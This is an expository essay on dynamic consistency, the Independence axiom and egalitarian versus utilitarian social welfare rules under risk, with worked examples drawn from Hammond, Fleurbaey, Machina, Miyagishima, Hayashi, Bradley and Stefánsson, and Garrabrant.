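Stéphane Zuber reached a related result in 2016 for a broad class of preferences under uncertainty. He found that society can respect the Pareto principle consistently only if everyone, including society, maximises expected utility with the same probabilities. These results are the strongest support for the view that consistency leads to a sum of utilities, but they all assume a Pareto condition on people's prospects, which Hammond's tree argument doesn't supply.

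### Which premises the opponents reject

It takes several premises to get from a forward-looking agent to one that adds up welfare, and opponents of the argument reject different ones. Hammond's main opponents on Independence are Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen, though Hammond admits that he may be misreading Machina.

| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| A node inside a tree should be treated like the start of a new tree | McClennen, who defends resolute choice, and Machina, on Hammond's reading |
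| An agent must have a complete ordering of its options | Isaac Levi, Teddy Seidenfeld and Truman Bewley |
| A plan is available even if the agent foresees abandoning it | Levi, Seidenfeld and Jordan Howard Sobel |
| Preferences are continuous | Supporters of ex post leximin |
| Society ranks gambles by expected utility | Diamond, and other supporters of ex ante rules |
| An option that gives everyone a higher expectation is better | Adler and Sanchirico, and other supporters of ex post rules |

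Broome and Machina also discuss a way to account for fairness without rejecting any of these premises, which is to describe the consequences differently. If it matters that Bob had a fair chance, treating Ann after she wins a toss is a different consequence from treating her without a toss. Hammond accepts this redescription and suggests counting equality of opportunity among the things that make a person's life go well.

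## Egalitarian rules that already take expected values

Hammond's argument doesn't specify how to score final outcomes, so an egalitarian can accept it and choose a score that penalises inequality. Hammond, Broome, Adler and Sanchirico, and Fleurbaey have all defended rules of this kind. But such a rule sometimes rejects an option that gives everyone a higher expectation.

Hammond came to the position as an egalitarian. He tells Mongin about an unpublished paper he had planned to present in 1980. It showed that when people disagree about probabilities, an allocation that starts out equal and efficient by everyone's expectations will rarely leave them equal once events unfold. This made him uneasy. The paper he presented instead appeared in 1983 as *Ex-Post Optimality as a Dynamically Consistent Objective for Collective Choice Under Uncertainty*. In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey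 (2006) describes its argument as combining dynamic consistency with the requirement that decisions depend only on future possibilities.

Hammond and Broome keep the utilitarian sum but adjust each person's utility to include the evaluator's concern about distribution. Suppose having less than someone else counts as a harm equal to half the gap. If Ann has 10 and Bob has 0, Ann contributes 10 and Bob contributes −5, for a total of 5. An equal distribution of 3 each totals 6, so it ranks higher. Fleurbaey finds this approach attractive but unfinished, because neither author works out how large the adjustment should be. Adler and Sanchirico instead leave each person's welfare unadjusted, apply an inequality-averse function to each possible outcome, and then take the expected value.

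### What everyone gives up

Suppose a coin toss gives Ann and Bob either (10, 0) or (0, 10), so each expects 5. The alternative gives each of them 1 for certain. Ex post maximin scores the coin toss at 0, because one of them always ends up with nothing, and the alternative at 1. It therefore selects the alternative, even though this cuts each person's expected welfare by four fifths. Less extreme rules reduce expected welfare by less.

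| Rule | Score of the coin | Score of a sure (1, 1) | Sure amount each that ties with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Ex post prioritarianism, square roots | 3.16 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ex post maximin | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adler and Sanchirico prove that every egalitarian rule has this problem in some cases when applied ex post. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets which share of an unequal distribution, each expects the average of the two shares. An egalitarian rule ranks a guaranteed equal split of the same total above the unequal distribution. It will usually still do so if both equal shares are cut slightly, even though both people would then expect more from the coin toss.

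Their own example has two people, Janet and John, who start equally well off. One policy adds 900 units of welfare to one of them, chosen at random, and the other adds 400 to each. Suppose we score each outcome by the total gain minus a tenth of the gap between them. The gamble scores 810 and the certain policy 800, so this mildly egalitarian rule favors the gamble. But if the certain policy gave them 440 each, it would score 880 and rank above the gamble, even though each person's expected gain from the gamble is 450.

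Defenders of ex ante Pareto find this hard to accept, since Janet and John would both vote for the gamble. If the rule is meant to benefit them, it is unclear whom the planner serves by refusing. Under maximin, the welfare lost by refusing also grows with the population. Suppose a vaccine raises everyone's welfare from 50 to 60, except for one person in a million, who dies and gets 0. Nobody knows who that will be, so everyone's expected welfare is slightly below 60. Ex post maximin scores the vaccine at 0 and rejects it, whereas a square-root prioritarian would easily accept it.

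### What the planner knows and the people do not

Fleurbaey replies that Janet and John agree only because they don't know how the coin will land. Whichever way it lands, one of them will lose, and the loser would have opposed the gamble if they had known. Economists normally give informed preferences precedence over uninformed ones. The planner doesn't know who will lose either, but does know the final pattern of welfare, which is all that an impartial judgement of the outcome requires.

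Fleurbaey develops this idea in the 2006 paper with a device that carries the name of a prize's winner. If we can read the name and it is Ann's, the device is equivalent to giving Ann the prize. An impartial evaluator should judge the situation equally good if the name is Bob's. Since the evaluation is the same for either name, it should not change if nobody can read the name. He argues that a coin toss is another such device, because the starting conditions already determine the winner. He adds that a truly random device would make no practical difference, because we would still be certain that one person will win and the other will lose.

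This reply weakens the appeal to unanimity, but it doesn't settle which option is better. In the choice between the coin and a sure (1, 1), the informed loser would gain 1 from refusing the coin, and the informed winner would lose 9. Fleurbaey gives priority to the informed preferences of the worse-off person, while a utilitarian with the same information would choose the coin. So the argument defends egalitarians against the charge of ignoring what everybody wants, but it gives utilitarians little reason to become egalitarians.

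### Risks that everyone shares

The argument from ignorance doesn't apply when everyone will get the same outcome. Suppose a coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 16 each or 4 each, and the alternative is a sure 9.5 each. No inequality can arise, and the planner knows no more than they do. The toss gives each of them an expected 10. Yet an ex post prioritarian who adds up the square roots of the two amounts scores the toss at 6, the average of 8 and 4, and the sure option at 6.16. The rule therefore picks the sure option against both people's interests before the toss, and equality can't justify this.

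Fleurbaey's solution, which he set out in 2009 and published in a journal in 2010, is to change the scale on which the rule scores outcomes. The equally distributed equivalent of a distribution is the welfare level that would be exactly as good if everyone had it. With square roots and n people, its formula is

e(u) = ((√u₁ + … + √uₙ) / n)².

If Ann has 9 and Bob has 1, their average welfare is 5, but the equally distributed equivalent is ((√9 + √1) / 2)² = 4. Under this rule, removing the inequality is therefore worth a loss of up to 1 in average welfare. The expected equally distributed equivalent is the probability-weighted average of the equally distributed equivalents of the possible outcomes.

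Suppose a coin toss gives Ann and Bob either (9, 1) or (16, 4). Fleurbaey's rule averages the equally distributed equivalents of these outcomes, 4 and 9, so it values the toss at 6.5 and ranks it above a sure 6.4 each. The rule that averages sums of square roots scores the toss at 5 and the sure option at 5.06, so it ranks the sure option higher. Both rules rank all certain outcomes in the same way. They differ under risk because averaging a concave score like the square root creates an aversion to risk as well as to inequality, and Fleurbaey's rule removes the extra aversion to risk by converting the score back into welfare units before averaging. Fleurbaey's rule follows expected welfare when everyone shares the same fate, as with 16 each or 4 each, and agrees with the ordinary ex post rule when chance only decides who gets which share.

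Fleurbaey derives this rule from conditions that don't refer to expected social welfare. When outcomes are certain, more for everyone must be better. When everyone faces the same gamble, a higher expectation for everyone must also be better. The last condition, which he calls dominance, is that an option must be at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every possible state. He defends dominance by imagining an all-knowing adviser who shares the planner's values. If one option has the better result in every state, the planner can predict the adviser's recommendation without knowing the state, and should follow it.

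The proof takes two steps. First, replace each possible outcome with one that gives everybody its equally distributed equivalent. The new outcome is exactly as good in every state, so by dominance the option as a whole is exactly as good. Now everyone faces the same gamble, so the option with the higher expectation is better. That expectation is the expected equally distributed equivalent. (If the ranking isn't continuous, the number may fail to settle ties.)

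Ex post maximin belongs to this family because, under maximin, the equally distributed equivalent of a distribution is its lowest welfare level. An ex post maximin agent is therefore not cautious about shared risks and can even seek them out. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have welfare 1 if they live and 0 if they die. Each of the three options below has one expected death.

| Option | Chance of no deaths | Chance of one death | Chance of two deaths | Ex post maximin |
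|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob dies for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each has a separate even chance of dying | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One coin decides whether both live or both die | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rule chooses the option with the largest risk of killing everyone. Many people would rank that option last, a preference that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney called catastrophe avoidance. But many would also prefer the second option to the first, because it spreads the risk more fairly. Keeney showed that no expected-value rule based on the number of deaths can satisfy both preferences. Each step down the table takes half a unit of probability from "one death" and divides it equally between "no deaths" and "two deaths". A rule that is linear in probabilities must approve both steps or neither. Fleurbaey suggests that people want to avoid catastrophes mostly because losing a whole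 generation would endanger later ones. A planner who includes future people in the population would already have counted that harm separately.

### Leximin and very small risks

This method doesn't work directly for leximin, because no real-valued score reproduces its ranking when welfare can take any value on a continuous scale. With two people, leximin ranks (x, x + 1) above (x, x) for every level x, so there must be a gap between their scores. For any higher level y, (y, y) ranks above (x, x + 1), so the gap for y lies above the gap for x. Each gap contains at least one fraction, and gaps that don't overlap contain different ones. The score would therefore require a different fraction for every real number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

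Fleurbaey's ex post leximin instead compares expected welfare rank by rank, starting with the lowest. Suppose Ann and Bob get (2, 10) if a fair coin lands heads and (8, 4) if it lands tails. The lowest level is Ann's 2 on heads and Bob's 4 on tails, so the expected lowest level is 3, and the expected highest level is 9. Getting (3, 8) for certain ties with the coin flip at the lowest rank but is worse at the next, so the rule prefers the coin flip. The rule satisfies Independence, so an agent that applies it to complete final outcomes has no reason to abandon a plan.

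Ex post leximin's lack of continuity matters most when risks are very small. Suppose an action would give everyone except the worst-off person another 1,000 units of welfare, but had a one-in-a-billion chance of lowering the worst-off person's welfare from 5 to 4. Ex post leximin rules out the action, however large the benefits to others.

The rule still allows some risks to the worst-off person. If the same action also gave that person a sure extra 0.000001, the rule would allow it, even if the one-in-a-billion accident left them with 0, because the expected loss would be only about 0.000000005. Unlike the decision-theory version of maximin, the rule lets a benefit to the worst-off rank offset a risk to that rank when the benefit's expected value is larger. It only rules out offsetting that risk with benefits to higher ranks.

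Uncertainty also removes much of the practical difference between leximin and maximin, which differ only when options tie at the lowest level. Almost any real action slightly changes the prospects of whoever ends up worst off, so exact ties in expected welfare will be rare. An agent that estimates these prospects precisely will almost never need to compare options by the welfare of the second-worst-off person.

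One way to restore continuity is to multiply each rank's expected welfare by a fixed weight, largest for the worst off, and add the results. Fleurbaey calls these rules generalized Gini criteria. He shows that they are the only continuous rules that treat people alike, satisfy dominance and respect everyone's expectations whenever risk can't change who is better off than whom. With a weight of 1,000 on the lower rank and 1 on the higher, the rule would accept any risk below one in a thousand of lowering the worse-off person's welfare by one unit in return for a sure gain of one unit for the other person. These rules again sum welfare across people, although each person's weight depends on their rank.

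A rule like this can agree with leximin about riskless outcomes if welfare comes in whole steps. For two people with levels from 0 to 9, the score "ten times the lower level plus the higher level" produces exactly the leximin ranking. For example, (5, 5) scores 55 and (4, 9) scores 49. An agent that maximises the expected value of this score satisfies both Independence and continuity, but it accepts some small risks to the worst-off person. The multiplier determines how small those risks must be. With a multiplier of 1,000, the agent would rank riskless outcomes the same way but accept far less risk.

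### People whom the choice does not affect

Ex post egalitarian rules of Fleurbaey's kind have another drawback when a choice affects only some people. It seems reasonable that if everyone in a group faces the same risk, and everyone else's welfare is fixed, an option is better when it gives everyone in the group higher expected welfare. Fleurbaey shows that an egalitarian who accepts dominance must reject this principle. Here are the three options in his example, with numbers chosen for convenience.

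| Option | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Ann gambles | 4.1, 2 | 0.1, 2 | 1.05 |
| Shared gamble | 2.9, 2.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.9 |

By the principle, Ann's gamble is better than the safe option, because it affects only her and raises her expectation to 2.1. The safe option is better than the shared gamble, where both people expect 1.9. But a maximin planner ranks the shared gamble above Ann's gamble whichever way the coin lands, since the lowest level is 2.9 against 2 on heads and 0.9 against 0.1 on tails. Dominance then puts the shared gamble above Ann's, so the rankings form a cycle. The same cycle appears for milder egalitarian rules, with smaller adjustments to the numbers. Fleurbaey proves that, given dominance, only weighted sums of expected welfare fit the principle, apart from ties.

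Ex post maximin avoids the circle by ranking Ann's gamble last. It would stop her from taking a favourable risk that affects nobody else, and only because Bob has 2. If Bob had 5, the lowest level would always be Ann's, and the rule would let her gamble. In *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) conclude that an egalitarian must choose among irrationality, paternalism and decisions that depend on people they don't affect. They reach much the same conclusion when they let the value of an outcome depend on what might have happened instead.

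If a planner applies ex post maximin to everyone who has ever lived, all the options tie, because the worst-off person is probably someone already dead whose welfare no option can change. Leaving out the dead would avoid this, but Fleurbaey points out that the evaluation would then depend on when it is made. Hammond similarly tells Mongin that maximising average welfare is dynamically inconsistent unless the average counts everyone who has lived since the origin of *Homo sapiens*. He prefers total utilitarianism partly because the welfare of distant ancestors then makes no difference to current decisions.

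### When the rule forgets what people have already received

The same problem can arise among living people, without any risk. Suppose a planner has 4 units of welfare to distribute on each of two days. The plan is to give all 4 to Ann on day one and all 4 to Ben on day two, for totals of (4, 4). If the planner applies maximin to totals, this plan is best, and it remains best on day two. But if the planner applies maximin to day two alone, they split that day's units, because giving all 4 to Ben would leave Ann with 0 that day, while splitting them gives each person 2. The totals are then (6, 2).

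Taking expected values can't prevent this reversal, because nothing in the example is uncertain. It happens because the planner switches from evaluating two days' welfare to evaluating one. A utilitarian can ignore day one, since it adds the same 4 units to the total under every option, but an egalitarian has to count it. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's lifetime welfare falls in between, because they must count the past welfare of everyone the decision affects but can ignore people who have died.

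Miyagishima (2023), in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, proves that a rule that respects people's own preferences about their lives can't both help the worst off regardless of the past and be consistent over time. His example concerns Al and Bill, whose consumption continues indefinitely. In the first period, Al consumes 20 and Bill consumes nothing. Both judge their lives by adding up consumption over time, with each period counting half as much as the one before. The table lists what each person consumes under each option, in the first period and then in every later period.

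| Option | Al | Bill | Equivalent constant consumption (Al, Bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 20, then 0 | 0, then 10 | 10, 5 |
| Transfer | 20, then 2 | 0, then 8 | 11, 4 |

The last column shows the steady level of consumption, starting in the first period, that each person would find exactly as good as their first-period and later amounts. With these preferences, it is the average of the two.

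1. In the second period, Al has nothing from now on and Bill has 10. A rule that helps the worst off regardless of the past prefers the transfer.
2. If the rule is consistent over time, it must also prefer the transfer in the first period.
3. Al and Bill are each indifferent between what they get and its constant equivalent. A rule that respects this indifference must therefore rank a steady (11, 4) above a steady (10, 5).
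4. But the steady (10, 5) is better for the worst-off person from the start, so the rule should rank it higher.

The formal proof uses slightly different numbers because it assumes only that the rule favours a transfer to someone who would otherwise have nothing. Miyagishima drops this assumption. He argues that if Al wasted his wealth while Bill saved, it isn't obvious that Bill should have to support him.

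He instead proposes a maximin rule that counts past consumption. For each person, it finds the constant level of consumption that would be as good for them as their whole life, including the part already over, and it chooses the option with the highest minimum level. In the example, the lowest level is 5 without the transfer and 4 with it, so the rule leaves Al with nothing. If Al had consumed only 6 in the first period, the levels would be 3 for Al and 5 for Bill without the transfer, and 4 for both with it, so the rule would help Al. In the two-day example, applying the same idea to totals gives Ben all 4 units on day two.

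Miyagishima proves that this is the only rule that is consistent over time, respects unanimous preferences, satisfies a continuity condition and favors reducing inequality between people whose consumption is constant from the start. His leximin version also counts a benefit to one person that harms nobody, and doesn't need the continuity condition. Neither rule requires people to have the same preferences.

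He hopes to avoid leaving people in severe poverty for past imprudence, and the rule does sometimes help them. With these numbers, however, Al gets nothing for the rest of his life. The formula also doesn't distinguish waste from bad luck. Al's 20 units count against him equally whether he squandered them or his family spent them on him before he could choose. The rule makes egalitarian plans consistent, but responsibility can justify its results only when people chose their past consumption.

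### Saving for later generations

Economists met the same difficulty in the 1970s when they applied John Rawls's maximin principle to saving. If each generation's welfare depends only on its own consumption, and there is no population growth or technical progress, maximin recommends no net saving. Any saving by the worst-off generation would lower the minimum, and benefits to its richer successors wouldn't count. Rawls suggested treating people as representatives of family lines who care about their descendants. According to *Intertemporal Justice*, a page on the History of Economic Thought website, Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta then claimed that maximin would lead to inconsistent plans. Guillermo Calvo criticised their formulation in 1978 and gave a different one.

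In Calvo's version, a generation's welfare is its own utility plus a discounted share of the next generation's welfare, which is defined the same way. The planner maximises the lowest welfare of any generation from the present onwards. Suppose the discount is one half, the first generation has utility 0, and the planner has two possible plans for its successors.

| Plan | Utility of generation 2 | Utility of each later generation | Welfare of generation 1 | Welfare of generation 2 | Welfare of each later generation |
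|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend early | 10 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 8 |
| Save more | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 11 | 10 |

At the start, generation 1 is worst off under both plans. The planner chooses to spend early because the lowest welfare is then 7 instead of 5.5. Once generation 1 is gone, the planner compares only the remaining generations. The lowest welfare is now 8 if generation 2 spends early and 10 if it saves more, so the planner abandons the original plan. If the planner still counted generation 1's interest in its descendants, spending early would remain the best plan.

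Calvo showed that reversals like this can happen but don't have to. He proved that in the standard model of economic growth, the same maximin rule gives a plan that later generations have no reason to change. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, extended this consistency result to a wide class of models and partly overturned an earlier result. He also confirmed that whether the best plan is consistent depends on the circumstances.

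## Sticking to the plan and remembering past chances

An agent with an ex post rule never abandons its plan, but it also has no reason to toss a coin for a single dose. Anyone who thinks the toss matters can still justify it by dropping the requirement that choice be forward-looking. An agent can then violate Independence and still carry out its plans, because what it should do now depends partly on what could have happened but didn't.

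### A mother who won't toss twice

Machina (1989) defends this view in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers giving each an even chance to any other split. Before she tosses a coin, Benjamin gets her to sign a statement that she would rather toss than give the treat to Abigail. Abigail wins. Benjamin produces the statement and demands another toss, since his mother now faces exactly the choice it describes. She replies, "You had your chance!" and gives Abigail the treat.

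Machina sides with the mother. In his view, a risk that someone has already borne is used up but still relevant. Her reply becomes a general method if she evaluates the whole plan at every choice, including the branches that chance has ruled out. If the coin had landed the other way, Benjamin would have had the treat. She can't change that part of the plan, so she chooses only what to do in the branch that occurred.

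| After Abigail wins, the mother | Abigail's chance over the whole plan | Benjamin's chance over the whole plan | Ex ante maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Abigail the treat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Tosses again | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.25 |
| Gives Benjamin the treat | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hayashi (2011) makes the same calculation in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, and Bradley and Stefánsson offer it as the reason not to toss again. A mother who tosses again only when Benjamin loses gives him a three in four chance of getting the treat. If she would also toss again when he wins, the chances stay even and the second toss only wastes time. Benjamin's demand for another toss is unfair because he makes it only after losing. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention a different explanation from the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen, that the treat belongs to Abigail once the coin has landed.

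The same method keeps the doctor with the older drug to her plan. After Bob wins the toss, treating him gives the whole plan a score of 0.5 and treating Ann gives it 0.1, so she treats Bob. If each change to the order takes 0.02 from both patients, she changes it once to follow the coin and then stops, because leaving the order alone scores 0.48 and changing it again scores 0.07. She also has an answer to Gustafsson's tree, in which the agent must either follow an inferior plan or act against its own preference. Gustafsson's argument requires her preference to be the same whether or not there was a toss, but she would rather treat Ann if there had been no toss and Bob after he has won one.

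McClennen's resolute chooser also treats Bob, but she does so because that was the plan. She may still think, looking only at what lies ahead, that treating Ann would be better. Her resolve lets her carry out a better plan than a sophisticated doctor can, but a useful habit can still require an act she no longer has any reason to do. Machina's mother avoids this difficulty, provided the missed branch really gives her a reason.

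### A social ranking that values the toss

Harsanyi's theorem leaves no room for the mother's preference, because it requires society to satisfy Independence. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep his condition that individuals maximise expected utility and a strong form of his Pareto condition, but replace Independence with two other requirements:

- **Mixture symmetry.** If society is indifferent between two options, it doesn't matter which of them a lopsided lottery favors. A lottery with odds of two to one for Ann is as good as one with odds of two to one for Bob. Independence implies this but also requires more.
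- **Randomisation preference.** If society is indifferent between two options, but some people prefer one and some the other, an even toss is strictly better than either. This contradicts Independence, which would make the toss exactly as good as either option.

With continuity added, they prove that society must rank options by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, which can include squares and products of those utilities as well as multiples of them. One example for two people is a + b + ab, where a and b are their expected utilities. This isn't a sum over persons, because it includes the product ab. It scores the dose to Ann at 1, a two-to-one lottery at 1.22 and an even toss at 1.25.

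According to Hayashi, Epstein and Segal argue that this kind of ranking remains quadratic when it takes missed branches into account. The mother shows how. After Abigail wins, her expected welfare over the whole plan is a/2, where a is what she expects from now on. Benjamin's is (1 + b)/2, because he would have had the treat on the missed branch. Putting these into a + b + ab, multiplying by four and dropping the constant gives

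3a + 2b + ab.

The scores are now 3 for giving Abigail the treat, 2.75 for tossing again, and 2 for giving it to Benjamin. The product term still captures the mother's concern for fairness, and the lower weight on Benjamin's welfare reflects the chance he has already used up.

### A small cost and three people

Bradley and Stefánsson test the position on a case where keeping to the plan is wasteful. Three people, R, B and G, want one indivisible good. The planner can give it to R, who gets welfare 1, or toss a coin between B and G, which reduces the winner's welfare by a small amount ε. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the planner is an ex ante prioritarian who adds up the square roots of each person's expected welfare.

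| Plan | R expects | B expects | G expects | Score before the toss | Score after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the coin between B and G | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

Ex ante leximin has the same pair of preferences. Ex ante maximin is indifferent between the plans, since somebody expects nothing under each.

A naive planner tosses the coin and then gives the good to R because that saves 0.02. A sophisticated planner foresees this and gives the good to R without tossing. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic about coin tosses, which people use successfully all the time. They prefer what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice. The wise planner also works out in advance what she will do, but she counts the chances she has given people as benefits. Being given a real chance is good for B and G whichever way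 the coin lands, and she would destroy that benefit if she gave the good to R afterwards. She can therefore predict that she will follow the coin, so she tosses it.

An act after the toss can destroy a benefit from before it, odd as this may seem, because B's chance depends partly on what the planner would do if B won. If she would have given the good to R even then, B had no chance.

Bradley and Stefánsson compare only the two plans in the table, but their tree also allows the planner to give the good to R on heads and to G on tails. This third plan gives R an expectation of 0.5 and G 0.49, so it scores slightly more than tossing between B and G. The conflict then arises only on tails, when the planner could save 0.02 by giving the good to R. The doctor with the older drug is a cleaner test, because following the coin is the best of all her plans.

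The value of a chance also need not depend on a concern for equality. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, point out that a 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney is worth 1 and the chance is worth 0.6, tossing a coin between two patients produces 1.2 units of expected good, while giving the kidney to either of them produces 1. A planner who adds up the value of each person's prospects would toss the coin. The preference for a coin toss is evidence against Harsanyi's way of evaluating risk, but it doesn't show that summing over persons is wrong.

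A planner who values chances will sometimes refuse free information. If she learns that the coin has landed heads before she has decided who gets the good if it lands heads, she can no longer use it to give anyone a chance. Critics treat such refusals as a sign of irrationality. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this begs the question, since anyone who cares about chances should want to avoid learning the result too early.

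Bradley and Stefánsson don't defend every violation of Independence in this way. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", because they like to know their chances. If they learn before betting that the ball isn't green, both choices become a choice between red and black, so they can't keep both preferences. Bradley and Stefánsson see no reason to stick to the plan here, because the information has changed what the person knows about the odds and following the plan preserves no lasting benefit for anyone.

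They reject Reduction instead. Someone who will learn more before betting faces a different problem from someone who must bet at once, and can plan differently. They follow Hill (2020) here, who argues that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version removes the conflict with rules other than expected utility. They treat the Allais preferences similarly. A person who wants to rule out ending up with nothing should plan to take the sure million whenever the choice comes after the relevant uncertainty is resolved. The coin toss is the only one of the three cases that gives the agent a reason to act on what could have happened but didn't.

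### Updating the weights

Hayashi worries that an agent who simply carries out its earlier judgement is "no more than a 'slave' of the past". He wants the later judgement to agree with the earlier one and also make moral sense on its own terms. He therefore looks for properties of a social ranking that still hold when the ranking takes account of the past.

Hayashi begins with Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper. Each has two units of food, but the ant saves one for the winter while the grasshopper eats both in the summer. In the ancient version the ant keeps the remaining unit, and in Disney's version the ants share. An even split would give the ant 1 unit in the summer and 0.5 in the winter, and the grasshopper 2 and 0.5, which nobody would have chosen as a fair plan. But someone who considers only the winter can't explain why the ant should have everything. Hayashi's approach,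 like Miyagishima's rule, takes into account what each of them ate in the summer.

Under uncertainty, a missed outcome plays the same part as past consumption. Hayashi's conditions include Pareto, continuity, aversion to inequality, and the requirement that adding the same amount to everyone's welfare never changes the ranking. They leave two possibilities. One is a weighted sum of expected welfare. The other, for Ann and Bob, is

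−(v·e^(−λa) + w·e^(−λb)),

where a and b are their expected welfare, v and w are their weights, and λ measures aversion to inequality. When chance rules out a branch, the update works as follows:

1. Multiply each person's weight by e^(−λqm), where q was the probability of the missed branch and m is the welfare that person would have expected there. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
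2. Multiply λ by the probability of the branch that occurred.

In the example of the doctor with the older drug, suppose the weights start equal and λ starts at 2. Bob has won the toss. If he had lost, Ann would have had 1 and Bob 0.1. The update lowers Ann's weight to 0.29, raises Bob's to 0.71 and halves λ to 1. Treating Bob now scores −0.55 and treating Ann scores −0.75, so the doctor treats Bob. With the original weights and λ, the doctor would have treated Ann.

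Counting the missed branch changes maximin more. After Bob has won, a maximin doctor who counts that branch goes by the smaller of 1 + a for Ann and 0.1 + b for Bob, so she no longer treats the two patients interchangeably. Hayashi concludes that anonymity, the requirement that it not matter who gets what, fails after updating. His own formula also violates anonymity once the weights differ, but he never required it. Losing anonymity seems acceptable if Ann and Bob differ only in their history, because any two people with the same history would still be treated the same.

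A more serious consequence is that λ shrinks at every chance event. After ten fair tosses, it has fallen from 2 to about 0.002, and the formula ranks ordinary options almost exactly as a weighted sum of expected welfare would, with weights that depend on what each person missed. Under maximin, the present choice after ten tosses affects each person's expectation over the whole plan by only about a thousandth of what is at stake. The person with the worst missed prospects will therefore usually remain the worst off whatever the planner does, so the planner chooses for that person's benefit alone. An agent that began as an egalitarian and never started a new plan would eventually stop behaving like one. Hayashi also proves that, within his class, a ranking that ignores missed outcomes must be a sum with fixed weights, which is close to Hammond's conclusion.

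### A couple deciding where to live

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on theories of rational agency, extends the idea to chances that arise for unrelated reasons, which none of the examples so far relied on. His example is a married couple. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would go to Boston. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of getting a job offer in California, which would be far better for him and about as good as Boston for her. They decide to go to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't. This violates Independence, because adding the same chance of California to both cities reverses the couple's preference between them.

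Garrabrant's rule for two people with equal standing multiplies their expected utilities. The following numbers fit his story.

| Policy | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Someone might try to exploit them by waiting until they have chosen the policy with Atlanta and the job has fallen through, then offering to let them switch to Boston for a penny. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, so it seems they should pay. Garrabrant replies that they don't want to switch, because Bob did very well in the worlds where the job came through and can take a loss for Alice's sake in this one. The couple are "updateless", meaning they choose a policy by its value across all the possibilities they started with, including those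 they have since learned aren't real. Even if they had never discussed Atlanta and Boston before the job fell through, Garrabrant would have them ask which policy they would have chosen.

Some critics object that the couple could both do better with insurance, in which they go to Boston if the job falls through and Bob compensates Alice. Garrabrant answers that he chose a large decision because efficient compensation may be impossible. Others object that a couple has no preferences, only a procedure for settling disputes, so the example can't show that a rational agent may violate Independence. This second objection matters less for moral rules, which are meant to rank options for several people, than for questions about one person's own goals.

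But the example is less persuasive than the mother's. She tossed the coin to treat her children fairly, and someone had to go without. In Bob's case, an employer decides whether he gets the offer, and Alice gives up nothing to provide his chance. If he doesn't get it, he misses out on California and also has to live in the city he likes least. Garrabrant's reasoning requires Bob to count good fortune he never had as compensation he received.

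### Writing history into the outcome

One could also say that Bob goes to Atlanta because he made Alice a promise. His options are then "Boston with a broken promise" and "Atlanta with a kept one", and the couple may be maximising expected utility if their utility for a city depends on what chances came before it. This is Broome's reply to Diamond, applied to the couple. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but argue that this doesn't settle how to redescribe them, or whether one can do so without contradiction.

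If any difference in history can make two outcomes different, dynamic consistency rules out no series of choices. Even the naive doctor who pays twice to return to her first order could be someone who especially values treating Ann after two changes of mind. A sensible restriction is to treat two outcomes as different only when the difference gives somebody a reason to care. Bob's having had a fair chance gives such a reason, unlike the number of fees the doctor has paid. But anyone who accepts this restriction needs a separate argument that fair chances matter, because that doesn't follow from consistency.

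Redescription also has to apply throughout the tree. If "the dose goes to Ann after a fair toss" is a separate outcome at the later node, it must also be separate when the doctor considers the whole gamble at the start, or Reduction fails. Hammond's theorem raises a further problem because it covers every tree that can be built from the available consequences. If consequences include their own history, some of the trees his argument relies on can't be built. For example, no tree can guarantee "Ann wins a fair toss" without including a toss.

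The doctor treats Bob after he wins the toss, whether we describe her as looking back at the toss or count the toss as part of the result. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore leave the choice of description open. They say that the second description formally satisfies the forward-looking condition, but may not satisfy the idea behind it.

### Where the plan begins

An agent that scores whole plans has to decide when the plan started. Suppose the hospital drew one of ten tickets yesterday to allot its single dose. Nine of the tickets would have given the dose to Bob, but the hospital drew the tenth, which requires the doctor to choose between Ann and Bob now.

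| Today's choice | Ex ante maximin, starting today | Ex ante maximin, starting before yesterday's draw |
|---|---|---|
| Dose to Ann | 0 | 0.10 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Dose to Bob | 0 | 0 |

If the doctor starts today, she tosses a coin, but if she starts before the draw, Bob has had his chance and Ann gets the dose. She keeps to her plans with either starting point, so dynamic consistency gives no reason to prefer one. Hayashi's updating formula doesn't help, because it assumes an initial ranking with no history behind it.

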